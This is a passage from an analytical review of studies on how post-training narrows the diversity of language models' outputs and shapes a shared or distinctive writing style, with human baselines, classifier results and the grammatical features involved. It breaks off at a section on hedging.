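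RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it looks, because these models had not changed very much, and a model that still behaves like its base model will naturally keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right on the first attempt, the RL-Zero versions got between 50% and 61%, and Think got 93%. An AI judge found most of the RL-Zero models' stories about as good as the base model's. The rewards also came from automatic checks, so the result provides little evidence about rewards based on human preferences. It also provides little evidence on the separate dispute over whether this training creates new reasoning moves.

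### How much of the lost variety was error?

Some loss of variety is desirable. If a model gives 16 different answers to a sum, at most one is right, and training should remove the other 15. Karouzos and colleagues try to separate this removal of wrong answers from the narrowing of good ones, using six tasks where a program can check the result.

They measure the distance between all the answers to a prompt, and then between only the right answers. If the first distance falls sharply and the second stays the same, training has removed mistakes without reducing the variety of good solutions. If both fall, the right answers have also become more alike.

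On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among right answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. By this calculation, narrowing among right answers accounts for about 70% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues give slightly lower figures for the three mathematics tasks, between 57% and 64%. For IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format and length, the figure is 83%.

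The figure is below 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but the base model solved few of them, so there were few right answers to compare. The paper's text gives 38% for MBPP, another programming test, but the distances in its table imply 62% to 65% for the final models.

The narrowing has a practical drawback even where the answers are right. A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's by only 0.4 points. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, and when its attempts are nearly identical, the others rarely correct a mistake in one.

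The method can't be applied to stories or advice, since no program can mark them right or wrong. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while diversity in meaning fell by 63%. Some of the lost diversity was probably incoherence, but some may have been good, unusual stories, and these measures don't distinguish the two. Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their stage comparison because of this difficulty. Karouzos and colleagues kept them in, so their base figures include any rambling the base models produced.

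### Answering without the reasoning trace

Think models write out reasoning before they answer, which may push every attempt towards the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the model went directly to its answer. In the ordinary condition, they removed the reasoning before measuring, so they compared only final answers.

Switching off the reasoning lowered accuracy by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on the geometry problems, but variety mostly stayed low. The distance in meaning rose from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested questions. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, so users can't undo it this way.

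That holds for most tasks, but not for "every task category", as they put it. On all three summarisation tasks, variety rose considerably without the trace. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, most of the way back to the base model's 0.279. The summaries also became much worse. An AI judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference versions 98% of the time with the trace, but only 50% without it. The extra variety may therefore consist largely of bad summaries.

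### Which stage narrows the output?

Both studies find large changes at SFT. Their results for DPO differ. It changed Olmo 3 little in the first study, but the Instruct line lost 23 points at DPO in the second. Much of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. Fortier and colleagues used only open-ended prompts. On the four most comparable tasks in the other study (general requests, stories, PRISM and a set of real user questions), Instruct lost an average of about 56 points at SFT and 9 at DPO. The big losses at DPO were on news summaries, predicting what code does, some of the mathematics and TruthfulQA.

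Even for stories, though, the stage that reduces the branching factor most is not always the same. Yang and colleagues measured it on a story-writing task for Olmo 2, the previous generation. SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13-billion-parameter model. In a separate set of openly released models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, and to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new judgements on the model's latest answers avoided part of the second drop.

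Preference training therefore doesn't cause all of the narrowing. But a large drop in diversity during supervised fine-tuning still has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning could bring out a style that pretraining had already made likely, or it could teach the model to imitate a narrow set of answers.

### An experiment that could decide

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two base models on each of two sets of instruction data, repeating each of the four combinations three times. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

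Models that shared a base model resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. Grouping by base model scored 0.104 on a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by third parties.

This is evidence that pretraining is a source of habits, although a bias is not a writing style, none of the comparisons tested preference training, and the two main base models also differed in architecture. In this experiment, pretraining made models differ from one another, so it can make different companies' assistants alike only if the companies pretrain on similar text, which is likely if they collect it from the web.

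A version of this experiment for output diversity would fine-tune several base models on each of several SFT datasets. The datasets would share the same prompts and differ only in whether one model, several models or many people wrote the answers. The researchers would also have to test the base models with the same example-based prompts as the trained models, to provide the baseline that Fortier and colleagues lack. If the latent view is right, models should still describe time as a river however many people wrote the training answers, and base models whose most common answers differ should keep those differences after identical fine-tuning. If the data matter more, variety should increase with the number of sources, whichever base model is used.

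One team has already done the part that takes the most compute, which is pretraining comparable models on different text. *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained only on English text from before 1931, apart from any modern text that slipped in. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the team has also released a modern counterpart with the same architecture and the same amount of training compute. Fine-tuning both models on the same answers and asking each for metaphors would take fairly little additional compute.

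The project has already produced a small clue about where lists come from. The team fine-tuned the old-text model on material from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, then used preference training with a language model as the judge. Simon Willison's weblog quotes the team's remark that a smaller version came out of reinforcement learning "speaking in listicles". This is an anecdote about one model, but a model pretrained on text from before 1931 is unlikely to have learned listicles from the web, and the AI judge is a much more likely source. Pretraining may well explain why so many models call time a river, yet have little to do with their use of bullet points.

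## The view that there is no single style

There are good reasons to doubt that the assistants share a style, as both explanations so far assume. A classifier can tell which assistant wrote an answer with very few mistakes, which would be hard if they all wrote alike. The best-known evidence that models converge relied on a comparison so lenient that almost any group of writers would have looked uniform.

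### What gives a model away

The classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* could partly tell four sizes of Qwen apart, but it did much better on models from different companies. The researchers collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), trained the classifier on 10,000 per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then retrained it on altered answers to find out what it was relying on.

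| What the classifier was given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys the grammar and the order of the ideas, so the 88.9% must come from which words a model uses and how often. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used phrases like "according to" and "based on". Even the most common words differed in frequency, with Claude using "the" and "and" much less than the other models.

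The classifier still got nine answers in ten right after paraphrasing or translation had replaced the words. The researchers take this as evidence that the models differ in meaning as well as wording. That may be true, but a paraphrase usually keeps the order of the points, the amount of detail and roughly the length, and any of these could identify a model. A summary removes most of these features, and accuracy on summaries fell to 58.1%, still nearly three times chance.

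The formatting result is the hardest to reconcile with a single assistant style, because headings, bold text and lists are supposed to be what the assistants have in common. Claude, for example, left many answers without bold text or headings, while the other four used them more often. In a separate test on four base models, formatting alone identified the right model only 38.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, probably because base models mostly write plain text. Post-training therefore seems to give each model its own formatting habits, although the comparison is loose because the base models were continuing web pages and the assistants were answering questions.

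### Recognisable but close together

Two models can be easy to tell apart even when their styles are close. Suppose one assistant's answers average 18 words per sentence and another's average 19, and each assistant's answers are normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of one word. The best way to guess which assistant wrote an answer is to check which side of 18.5 it falls on, and this is right 69% of the time. If both assistants become more repetitive and the standard deviation shrinks to a quarter of a word, the same rule is right 98% of the time, although the averages haven't moved. If people's answers range from 8 to 35 words per sentence, the two assistants are still practically the same by comparison.

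A classifier can therefore be highly accurate because each model's answers have become less varied. Whether the models also share a style depends on how the differences between them compare with the differences between people, which a classifier trained only on model answers can't measure.

Another experiment in the same paper hints that some models have similar styles. The researchers trained a classifier on five models, then made it assign a sixth model's answers to one of the five. When Grok was left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also attributed most of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT when each was left out. Since the classifier had to pick one of the five, the Grok result shows only that Grok is closer to ChatGPT than to the other four, and it could still be far from all of them.

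Imitation is one possible reason. The researchers fine-tuned the base models Llama and Gemma on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When they fine-tuned copies of Qwen on answers from two different assistants, the classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The example answers evidently affect these surface habits much more than the base model does. Itzhak and colleagues found that the base model matters more for cognitive biases, so a model's surface habits and its biases may well come from different stages of training.

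*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* examines which features models share by comparing answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts. It found that answers from two different models were 1.7 times as far apart in overall meaning as two answers from the same model. The ratio was 2.2 for the use of lists and about 5 for headings and stock openings. By this measure, the models were more alike in what they said and whether they used lists than in their use of headings and stock openings.

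The same researchers followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Differences between the families in their use of lists shrank by about 40%, while differences in stock closings nearly tripled and differences in vocabulary richness grew by 78%. The families therefore did not simply converge or diverge. Model sizes varied from year to year, so these trends have no single clear cause.

They also asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were. Of the features measured, shared use of lists correlated most strongly with the ratings for form (0.59), while stock openings and closings correlated only weakly. Assistants might therefore look increasingly alike to readers in the same years that a classifier could find more differences between them.

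### The "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), did much to popularize the claim that models converge. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots, sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They measured similarity in meaning by the cosine similarity of embeddings, as in the work on Olmo 3.

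Individual models repeated themselves. For 79% of the pairings of one model with one prompt, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models gave answers that Jiang and colleagues described as two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

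For comparison, they used pairs of answers to different prompts, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison proves very little. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, some vocabulary and a rough length, so they would be far more similar than such a pair no matter who wrote them.

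Their alternative is to compare answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted answers shared by Jiang and colleagues by idea in two ways. Of the pairs with different ideas, 20% had a similarity above 0.8 when a language model labelled the ideas, and 32% did when they grouped the answers by their embeddings. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, so a score just above 0.7 doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea.

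Some of the effect remains. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs were above 0.8, two to three times the share among different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared, and that the published evidence can't establish a hivemind.

Their comparison may be too strict for detecting a shared style, though, because it uses only answers by models. If every assistant writes in the same dense, even-toned manner, that manner makes the river answer and the thief answer more similar, and the test then subtracts that added similarity along with the effect of the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues recognise this problem and tried to check for it with answers to unrelated prompts. Pairs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.111 and pairs from different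 models 0.109, so style appeared to add almost nothing. But that check can detect only a style that belongs to one model, because a style common to all of them would raise both numbers equally.

Embeddings detect style poorly. In the ratings from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's judgements of meaning but only 0.14 with their judgements of form, and the correlation with form was not statistically significant. The dispute over the hivemind is therefore mostly about whether models have the same ideas.

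### Rivers again

The criticism of the metaphor findings also partly supports the view that models share a style. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. In the 2,150 answers they had from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, mainly because there was hardly any weaving cluster.

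The other answers were spread over many rarer comparisons, but much of this variety came from five models that often listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86.

Time was also a convenient example. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics, including love, food and the internet, and time produced the least variety within each model.

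In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a prompt, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if each model's answers were unlike any other model's, and about 22, by Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate, if the models were interchangeable. An average of eight is consistent with models that are distinct but give many similar answers, though it is hard to say more without a count for 25 different people.

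### Does a different prompt help?

Jiang and colleagues also concluded that the remedy must come from training, because the sampling method they tried, min-p, left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They tried the easiest one, changing the prompt.

They wrote five new versions of the request for a metaphor and tested them on the same 12 topics and 15 models. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, another told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write, and a third told it that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the variety of the embeddings on most measures. With the poet prompt, the number of independent directions in which the pooled answers varied rose from about 14 to 45.

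The gain in the variety of ideas was less impressive. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the effective number of ideas increased only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

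This is decent evidence that the concentration on a few ideas is partly default behaviour, which users or companies can change without retraining the model. It is weaker evidence against a shared style, because most people who ask an everyday question don't first tell the assistant to adopt a persona, so they get the default.

Jiang and colleagues are more cautious in their appendix than in their main text. They acknowledge that the contrast between rivers and weavers may oversimplify creative expression, that embedding similarity may miss some of the variety, and that their study doesn't establish what causes the convergence. They also plan to test other sampling methods alongside changes to training, which allows for easier remedies than their conclusion about training suggests.

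### Comparing models with people

The evidence lacks a matched human baseline, meaning answers from many people to the same prompts, measured in the same way. If two people's answers to a prompt were typically as similar as two models' answers, the claim that models converge would fail. If 80% of people also compared time to a river, the models would be reproducing a human habit. The baseline would show whether the similarity between models is unusual, though not which stage of training caused it.

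Good baselines are becoming difficult to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants and discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and to 102 people, whom they recruited online and screened for bots. The tasks included listing unusual uses for a fork and naming ten unrelated words. For the statistical comparison, they kept one model from each of seven developers so that models from the same developer wouldn't inflate the similarity. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but people's answers still varied more. Wenger and Kenett chose tests with short, list-like answers so that differences in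 writing wouldn't affect the result, so the study is good evidence about ideas but almost none about style.

The closest thing to the missing comparison comes from Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote as training material for chat assistants. About three people had answered each prompt, and Davey and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 23 open models. With the same embedding model that Jiang and colleagues used, the average similarities were:

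- 0.857 between two answers from the same model
- 0.750 between answers from two different models
- 0.657 between answers from two different people

Models therefore differ from one another, but less than people do. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than two people were, and the eight exceptions all involved very small models whose output in some languages was incoherent. The pattern held on average in every language except Basque. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) also found that different models disagree with each other more than one model disagrees with itself, but it had no human answers for comparison, so its results don't show whether the models are unusually alike.

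These results also cast some doubt on the stricter test in the hivemind dispute. Two people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657, whether or not they expressed the same idea, while model answers expressing different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The prompts and languages differed between the two comparisons, so this is only a hint that models share something beyond the prompt that people don't.

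That something could be length. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585. Davey and colleagues cut all the answers to 500 characters and found that the gap between one model and different people hardly changed. But they didn't repeat this check for the comparison between different models, where the gap is less than half as large. Three human answers per prompt is also a small sample, and the study includes no model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

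There is also some evidence that models are becoming more similar. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance in meaning between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*. The second drop is small enough that it may depend on the measure used. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, embedding distance between models also fell, by 10% from 2024 to 2026, but a measure that matches answers sentence by sentence rose by 9.6%.

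The strong version of the no-single-style view, that models are no more alike than people, is therefore probably wrong, at least for the content of open models' answers. The weaker version, that each assistant has recognisable habits of its own, is clearly right. A decisive test of the strong version for form would take fairly little work. Davey and colleagues already have 448,500 model answers alongside human ones, and someone could score both for lists, headings and stock openings, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* did for its 18 models.

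## Do models write in a style of their own?

Embeddings mostly capture meaning, so evidence about a shared style has to come from wording and grammar. Linguists can count how often a model uses a construction and compare that with how often people use it in the same circumstances. Post-trained models from several companies overuse the same few constructions, which make their prose dense and heavy with nouns. The evidence on lists and headings is much less consistent, and in one comparison a base model used more of them than its post-trained version.

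### Counting grammar

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts and film scripts. They gave a model the first passage and asked it for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The second passage was the human author's own continuation, so the human and model continuations had the same starting point and genre.

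The researchers compared them using 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. The features include average word length, passives and hedging phrases, and a program can measure most of them as rates per 1,000 words. Two others are nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness", and present participial clauses. GPT-4o used two of these clauses in this sentence: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."

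GPT-4o used these clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. Suppose people use two per 1,000 words (an invented figure). A 500-word passage would then contain one on average if a person wrote it and 5.3 if GPT-4o did. If the clauses occur at random, 90% of GPT-4o's passages have at least three, compared with 8% of the human ones. Someone who attributed every passage with three or more to GPT-4o would be right about nine times in ten. Real writers vary more than this calculation assumes, so the rule would do worse in practice.

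Reinhart and colleagues combined these clues using a random forest, a classifier that builds many decision trees from the features and predicts who wrote a passage by combining the trees' votes.

### A dense style in post-trained models

The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. After the researchers removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation from all six. The classifier chose among seven sources (the six models and the human author) and was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model. It mistook 4.2% of the models' passages for human writing and 9.8% of the human passages for a model's.

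All four post-trained models used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations at about one and a half to two times. GPT-4o also joined phrases with words like "and" 1.9 times as often as people did, but used passives that name no agent only about half as often. It used the word "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages.

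The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates, and larger models were no closer than smaller ones. Reinhart and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference to post-training. That seems right for Llama, although nobody outside OpenAI can run the same comparison for GPT-4o. A simple classifier that only adds up the features could still tell the base models from human authors about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

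The post-trained models also differed from one another in style. Both versions of GPT-4o used more softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" than people did, while every version of Llama used fewer.

### Newer models and other genres

Llama 3 and GPT-4o are both from 2024, and the 500-word sample may have made the task too easy. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) object that a model in this design only has to continue the patterns in the text it is given. They instead described a situation to the model. For fiction, for example, they told it that it was taking part in an online writing forum and gave it a story prompt. They tested seven post-trained models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Apertus families on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and BBC news.

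The models again used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people in every genre, except in the Qwen models' stories. The same grammatical habit thus appears under two different methods and in models from several developers. Models may have learned it partly from one another's output, but probably not entirely, since Nieth and colleagues describe Apertus as trained on data that did not come from a teacher model.

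They also measured the overall distance between model and human texts with the maximum mean discrepancy. It compares two collections on all 67 features in their version of Biber's list, and it is zero only if the features have the same distribution in both. Two samples of human texts were rarely more than about 0.0025 apart, but every model was further than that from the human texts in every genre. Showing a model up to three human examples usually reduced the distance only a little.

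No model was the most human-like in every genre. Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus did in academic writing and how-to articles. In four of the five genres, the features varied less across most models' texts than across human texts, which is evidence that the models' style is narrower than human style as well as different from it. In conversation, the features varied more.

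Newspaper writing shows a similar loss of variety. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with versions that models wrote from the headline and the first three words. The older models were base models from 2023, and the newer ones were post-trained models such as Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. A detailed computer grammar of English identified the constructions in each sentence, and the researchers measured their variety with the Shannon index:

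variety = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of each construction. A text that uses four constructions equally often scores 1.39. If one of the four makes up 85% of the total and the others 5% each, the score falls to 0.59.

People used the most varied constructions, and the newer models used the least varied. For word types (grammatical classes such as "verb that takes an object"), however, the older models were more varied than people, and the newer ones had lost much of that variety. So a base model can also differ from people by being too varied.

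Short sentences almost disappeared from the newer models' text. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 1% to 4% of it, compared with 35% to 39% of the older models' text and 32% of the human text from 2025. The closest thing to a matched pair is two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, and the share fell from 38% in the older version to 4% in the newer one.

Post-training may not explain all of this. The older models continued the text, whereas the newer ones had instructions to write one paragraph, with a suggested length of two or three sentences. Fitting a news story into three sentences probably makes the sentences longer. The newer models also used fewer names, dates and measurements, which Gude and colleagues interpret as caution about stating falsehoods. Such caution would be sensible for a model that has seen only a headline, and it could reduce grammatical variety without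 any general preference for uniform prose.

### Is there one "AI language"?

Biber also grouped features that tend to occur together into dimensions. One runs from involved writing, such as a chat between friends, to informational writing, and another from narrative to non-narrative. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) used such dimensions to compare 16 models with human authors in English and Czech.

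*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and used the rest of that text for comparison. Base models simply continued the passage. Post-trained models tended to summarise it or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to ask them for a continuation in the same style.

People's style also drifts within a text. The second parts of the English texts were on average more informational than the first. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's average shift by a standard error calculated from the differences between the two parts of the human texts.

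Most models shifted English texts in the same directions, making them more informational and more explicit in their references, with less reliance on words such as "here" and "later" that depend on the situation. They hardly changed how narrative the texts were. Milička and colleagues call the shared directions "attractors", but they also cite a consensus that there is no single AI language, because ChatGPT and Gemini have recognisable styles of their own. Both can be true, because models can shift in the same direction by very different amounts. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters hardly shifted the texts, and its average shift was comparable to the difference between the two human parts.

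The shift also depended on genre. The researchers compared a text-continuation version of GPT-3.5 with the chat version and found that fiction changed most on the involved and narrative dimensions, while news and academic writing stayed fairly stable. This makes sense if post-training favours informational prose, because news reports are already informational. A study limited to news could therefore miss a shift that would be obvious in fiction.

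Style also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to a conversation. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5's style was closer to that of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short prompt. Some of what users recognise as an assistant's style may therefore come from these instructions rather than directly from training.

The shifts were much larger in Czech. The best model's overall score was about as bad as the worst scores in English, although the Czech score combines eight dimensions and the English score combines six. A model that can imitate an English novelist may do far worse with a Czech one, so results from English probably understate how uniform assistants sound in other languages.

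Milička and colleagues found that models from the same company often did not resemble one another, whereas Nieth and colleagues found that model families clustered together. The results probably differ because Milička and colleagues compared several generations of each company's models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, while Nieth and colleagues mostly compared different sizes from the same generation. The style of a company's models can change a good deal from one release to the next.

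### Base models and their lists

Both the grammatical evidence and a test of word-for-word overlap suggest that post-training moves models away from human writing. Anand and colleagues, whose AI detectors flagged far more post-trained than base-model text, also measured how much of each continuation appeared word for word in a large collection of mostly human text from before 2023. Starting from each word, they found the longest run of words that also appeared in the collection, then averaged the lengths. In news articles, the average was 11.74 words for human continuations, 7.78 for base models and 5.34 for post-trained models. The order was the same in fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and scientific abstracts.

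The human score is partly an artefact, because the collection included some of the sources that the human texts came from. The gap between base and post-trained models is more informative, but it was small for opinion pieces (5.11 against 4.78). The prompts also differed, since base models continued the raw text while post-trained models received a task description and a shorter opening. Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same raw prompt and found that detectors still flagged the post-trained versions 31 to 90 percentage points more often, but they did not report the same check for overlap. Low overlap is also not necessarily a fault, since an original writer would score low too.

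Two other studies seem to contradict this picture. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* found too many numbered lists in 12 of 13 models. It included five base models and found no significant difference between base and post-trained versions. In *The Last Fingerprint*, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used more markdown formatting, such as headings and bullets, than the post-trained version did. The table shows how much the designs differ.

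| Study | What the models wrote | Human comparison | Result for base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and colleagues | Continuations of many kinds of text | The next passage by the same author | Grammar closer to people |
| Anand and colleagues | Continuations in five genres | The rest of the same text | More overlap with human text |
| Gude and colleagues | News openings | *New York Times* openings | More varied, but also older |
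| *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* | Essays on 15 topics | A mixed collection of documents | No significant difference |
| *The Last Fingerprint* | Essays on ten topics | None for markdown | More markdown |

Differences in the task probably explain much of the conflict. A base model given 500 words of a novel is likely to continue in the novelist's style, and novels rarely contain bullet points. Given a request for an essay on remote work, the most likely continuation may be a web article with headings and a numbered list. Base models can therefore write much like people when they continue a person's text and still produce lists when the prompt resembles the start of an online guide.

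The human baseline in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* adds to the problem. The paper prompted models to write essays on subjects such as climate change and education reform, but it compared most of them with The Pile, a mixed collection that includes computer code and forum posts. People writing essays on the same topics might also use "in conclusion" far more often than it appears in The Pile. The paper attributes much of the excess to this change of context, but without human essays on the 15 topics, we can't tell how much of it would remain.

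Its percentages are also easy to misread because they give a model's rate as a share of the baseline rate. Numbered lists, at 1,949%, were about 19 times as common as in the baseline. Hedging words, at 83%, were slightly less common, not 83% more common.

The most extreme figure is 209,675%, for headings in the post-trained version of a small OLMo model. In the collection of human text used for OLMo, only 0.000042% of tokens were headings, so the model's rate is about one heading per 1,100 tokens, or roughly one per essay. Headings were about 800 times as common in The Pile. Measured against The Pile, the same model's figure would be about 260%.

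The finding of no significant difference rests on four pairs of models, in which the average score changed by −14%, +138%, +174% and +1,194% after post-training. A few extreme features dominate these averages, so even large changes failed to reach significance. The changes are weak evidence that post-training has an effect, and their lack of significance doesn't show that it has none.

The result from *The Last Fingerprint* is fragile for a different reason. The base model produced 28 markdown features in ten essays and the post-trained model produced 5, so one or two essays with long lists could account for most of the gap. The post-trained model's rate also varied, from about 0.5 features per 1,000 words in this comparison, which used a compressed copy of the model on a local computer, to 1.9 in the paper's main experiment.

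These studies do show that base models can already write lists, as the selection argument requires. After post-training, models vary widely in how often they use them. In the main experiment of *The Last Fingerprint*, GPT-4.1 used 6.3 markdown features per 1,000 words when asked for an ordinary essay, while GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B used none.

Em dashes are an even less reliable sign of AI authorship. In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and the two Llama models used none, while eight published human essays ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. GPT-4o used 4.1, slightly above the human average of 3.2, but Gude and colleagues found very few em dashes in its news paragraphs.

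### Lists and decomposition

Counts of grammatical constructions describe how a model writes and are only indirect evidence of how it thinks. A physicist may use many nominalisations in her papers and hardly any in messages to her sister without changing how she thinks. A model's overuse of nominalisations in stories is more suggestive of a cognitive style, because the genre doesn't call for them, but it could still be a habit of phrasing.

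Lists are harder to interpret because they look like a record of reasoning. An assistant that lists age, repair cost and energy use before recommending a new washing machine may have weighed each of them, or it may have settled on the recommendation first and then listed the usual considerations. The answer could be identical in both cases.

The layout, at least, is easy to remove. When *The Last Fingerprint* asked models for flowing prose without markdown, formatting fell to zero in 11 of the 12. In Claude Opus 4.6, em dashes also nearly disappeared, falling to 0.2 per 1,000 words, although the instruction did not mention them. Some models still used em dashes. The paper traces em dashes and bullets to one habit, but it did not check whether the remaining dashes separated points that a list would have put on separate lines.

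A better test would compare the content of advice given with formatting allowed and advice given in plain prose. Readers would mark each separate consideration in both. If the prose still went through age, cost and energy use one at a time, formatting alone would not explain the division. If it developed a single argument or told a story about a similar machine, the list format was probably producing the division. People would have to answer under the same two conditions, since they also mention several considerations when they give careful advice.

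Even then, a model might have learned to discuss considerations one by one without using them to reach its conclusion. Changing one fact at a time would help to detect this. If the repair price rises from £40 to £400, the recommendation and the paragraph on cost should change, while the paragraph on energy use should stay much the same. If changing the listed facts never changes the recommendation, the model isn't using them to reach it.

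The most revealing questions would be ones that a model gets wrong if it considers each part separately. Suppose a person asks about two medicines that are each safe alone but dangerous together. A model that considers each medicine separately would tend to approve both, while one that just usually writes in bullet points could give each medicine its own bullet and still warn against the combination.

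## Does training make models hedge?

People would describe the "it depends" in the washing-machine answer as hedging, but they use that word for several habits, and training may encourage one while discouraging another.

An assistant can express uncertainty in words, for example by saying that a rattle is "probably" a worn bearing. It can be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, so that when it names faults with 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. And it can stay neutral on a contested question. If someone asks whether the government should ban fox hunting, a neutral assistant gives the arguments on each side and doesn't choose. ("It depends" may be none of these, since the right choice really does depend on the repair bill.)

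A model can have one of these habits without the others. The sentence "Supporters want to prevent cruelty, and opponents want to protect rural jobs" takes no side but expresses no doubt. A model that writes "perhaps" in every sentence expresses uncertainty, but it is badly calibrated if nearly all its answers are right.

### Words that express uncertainty

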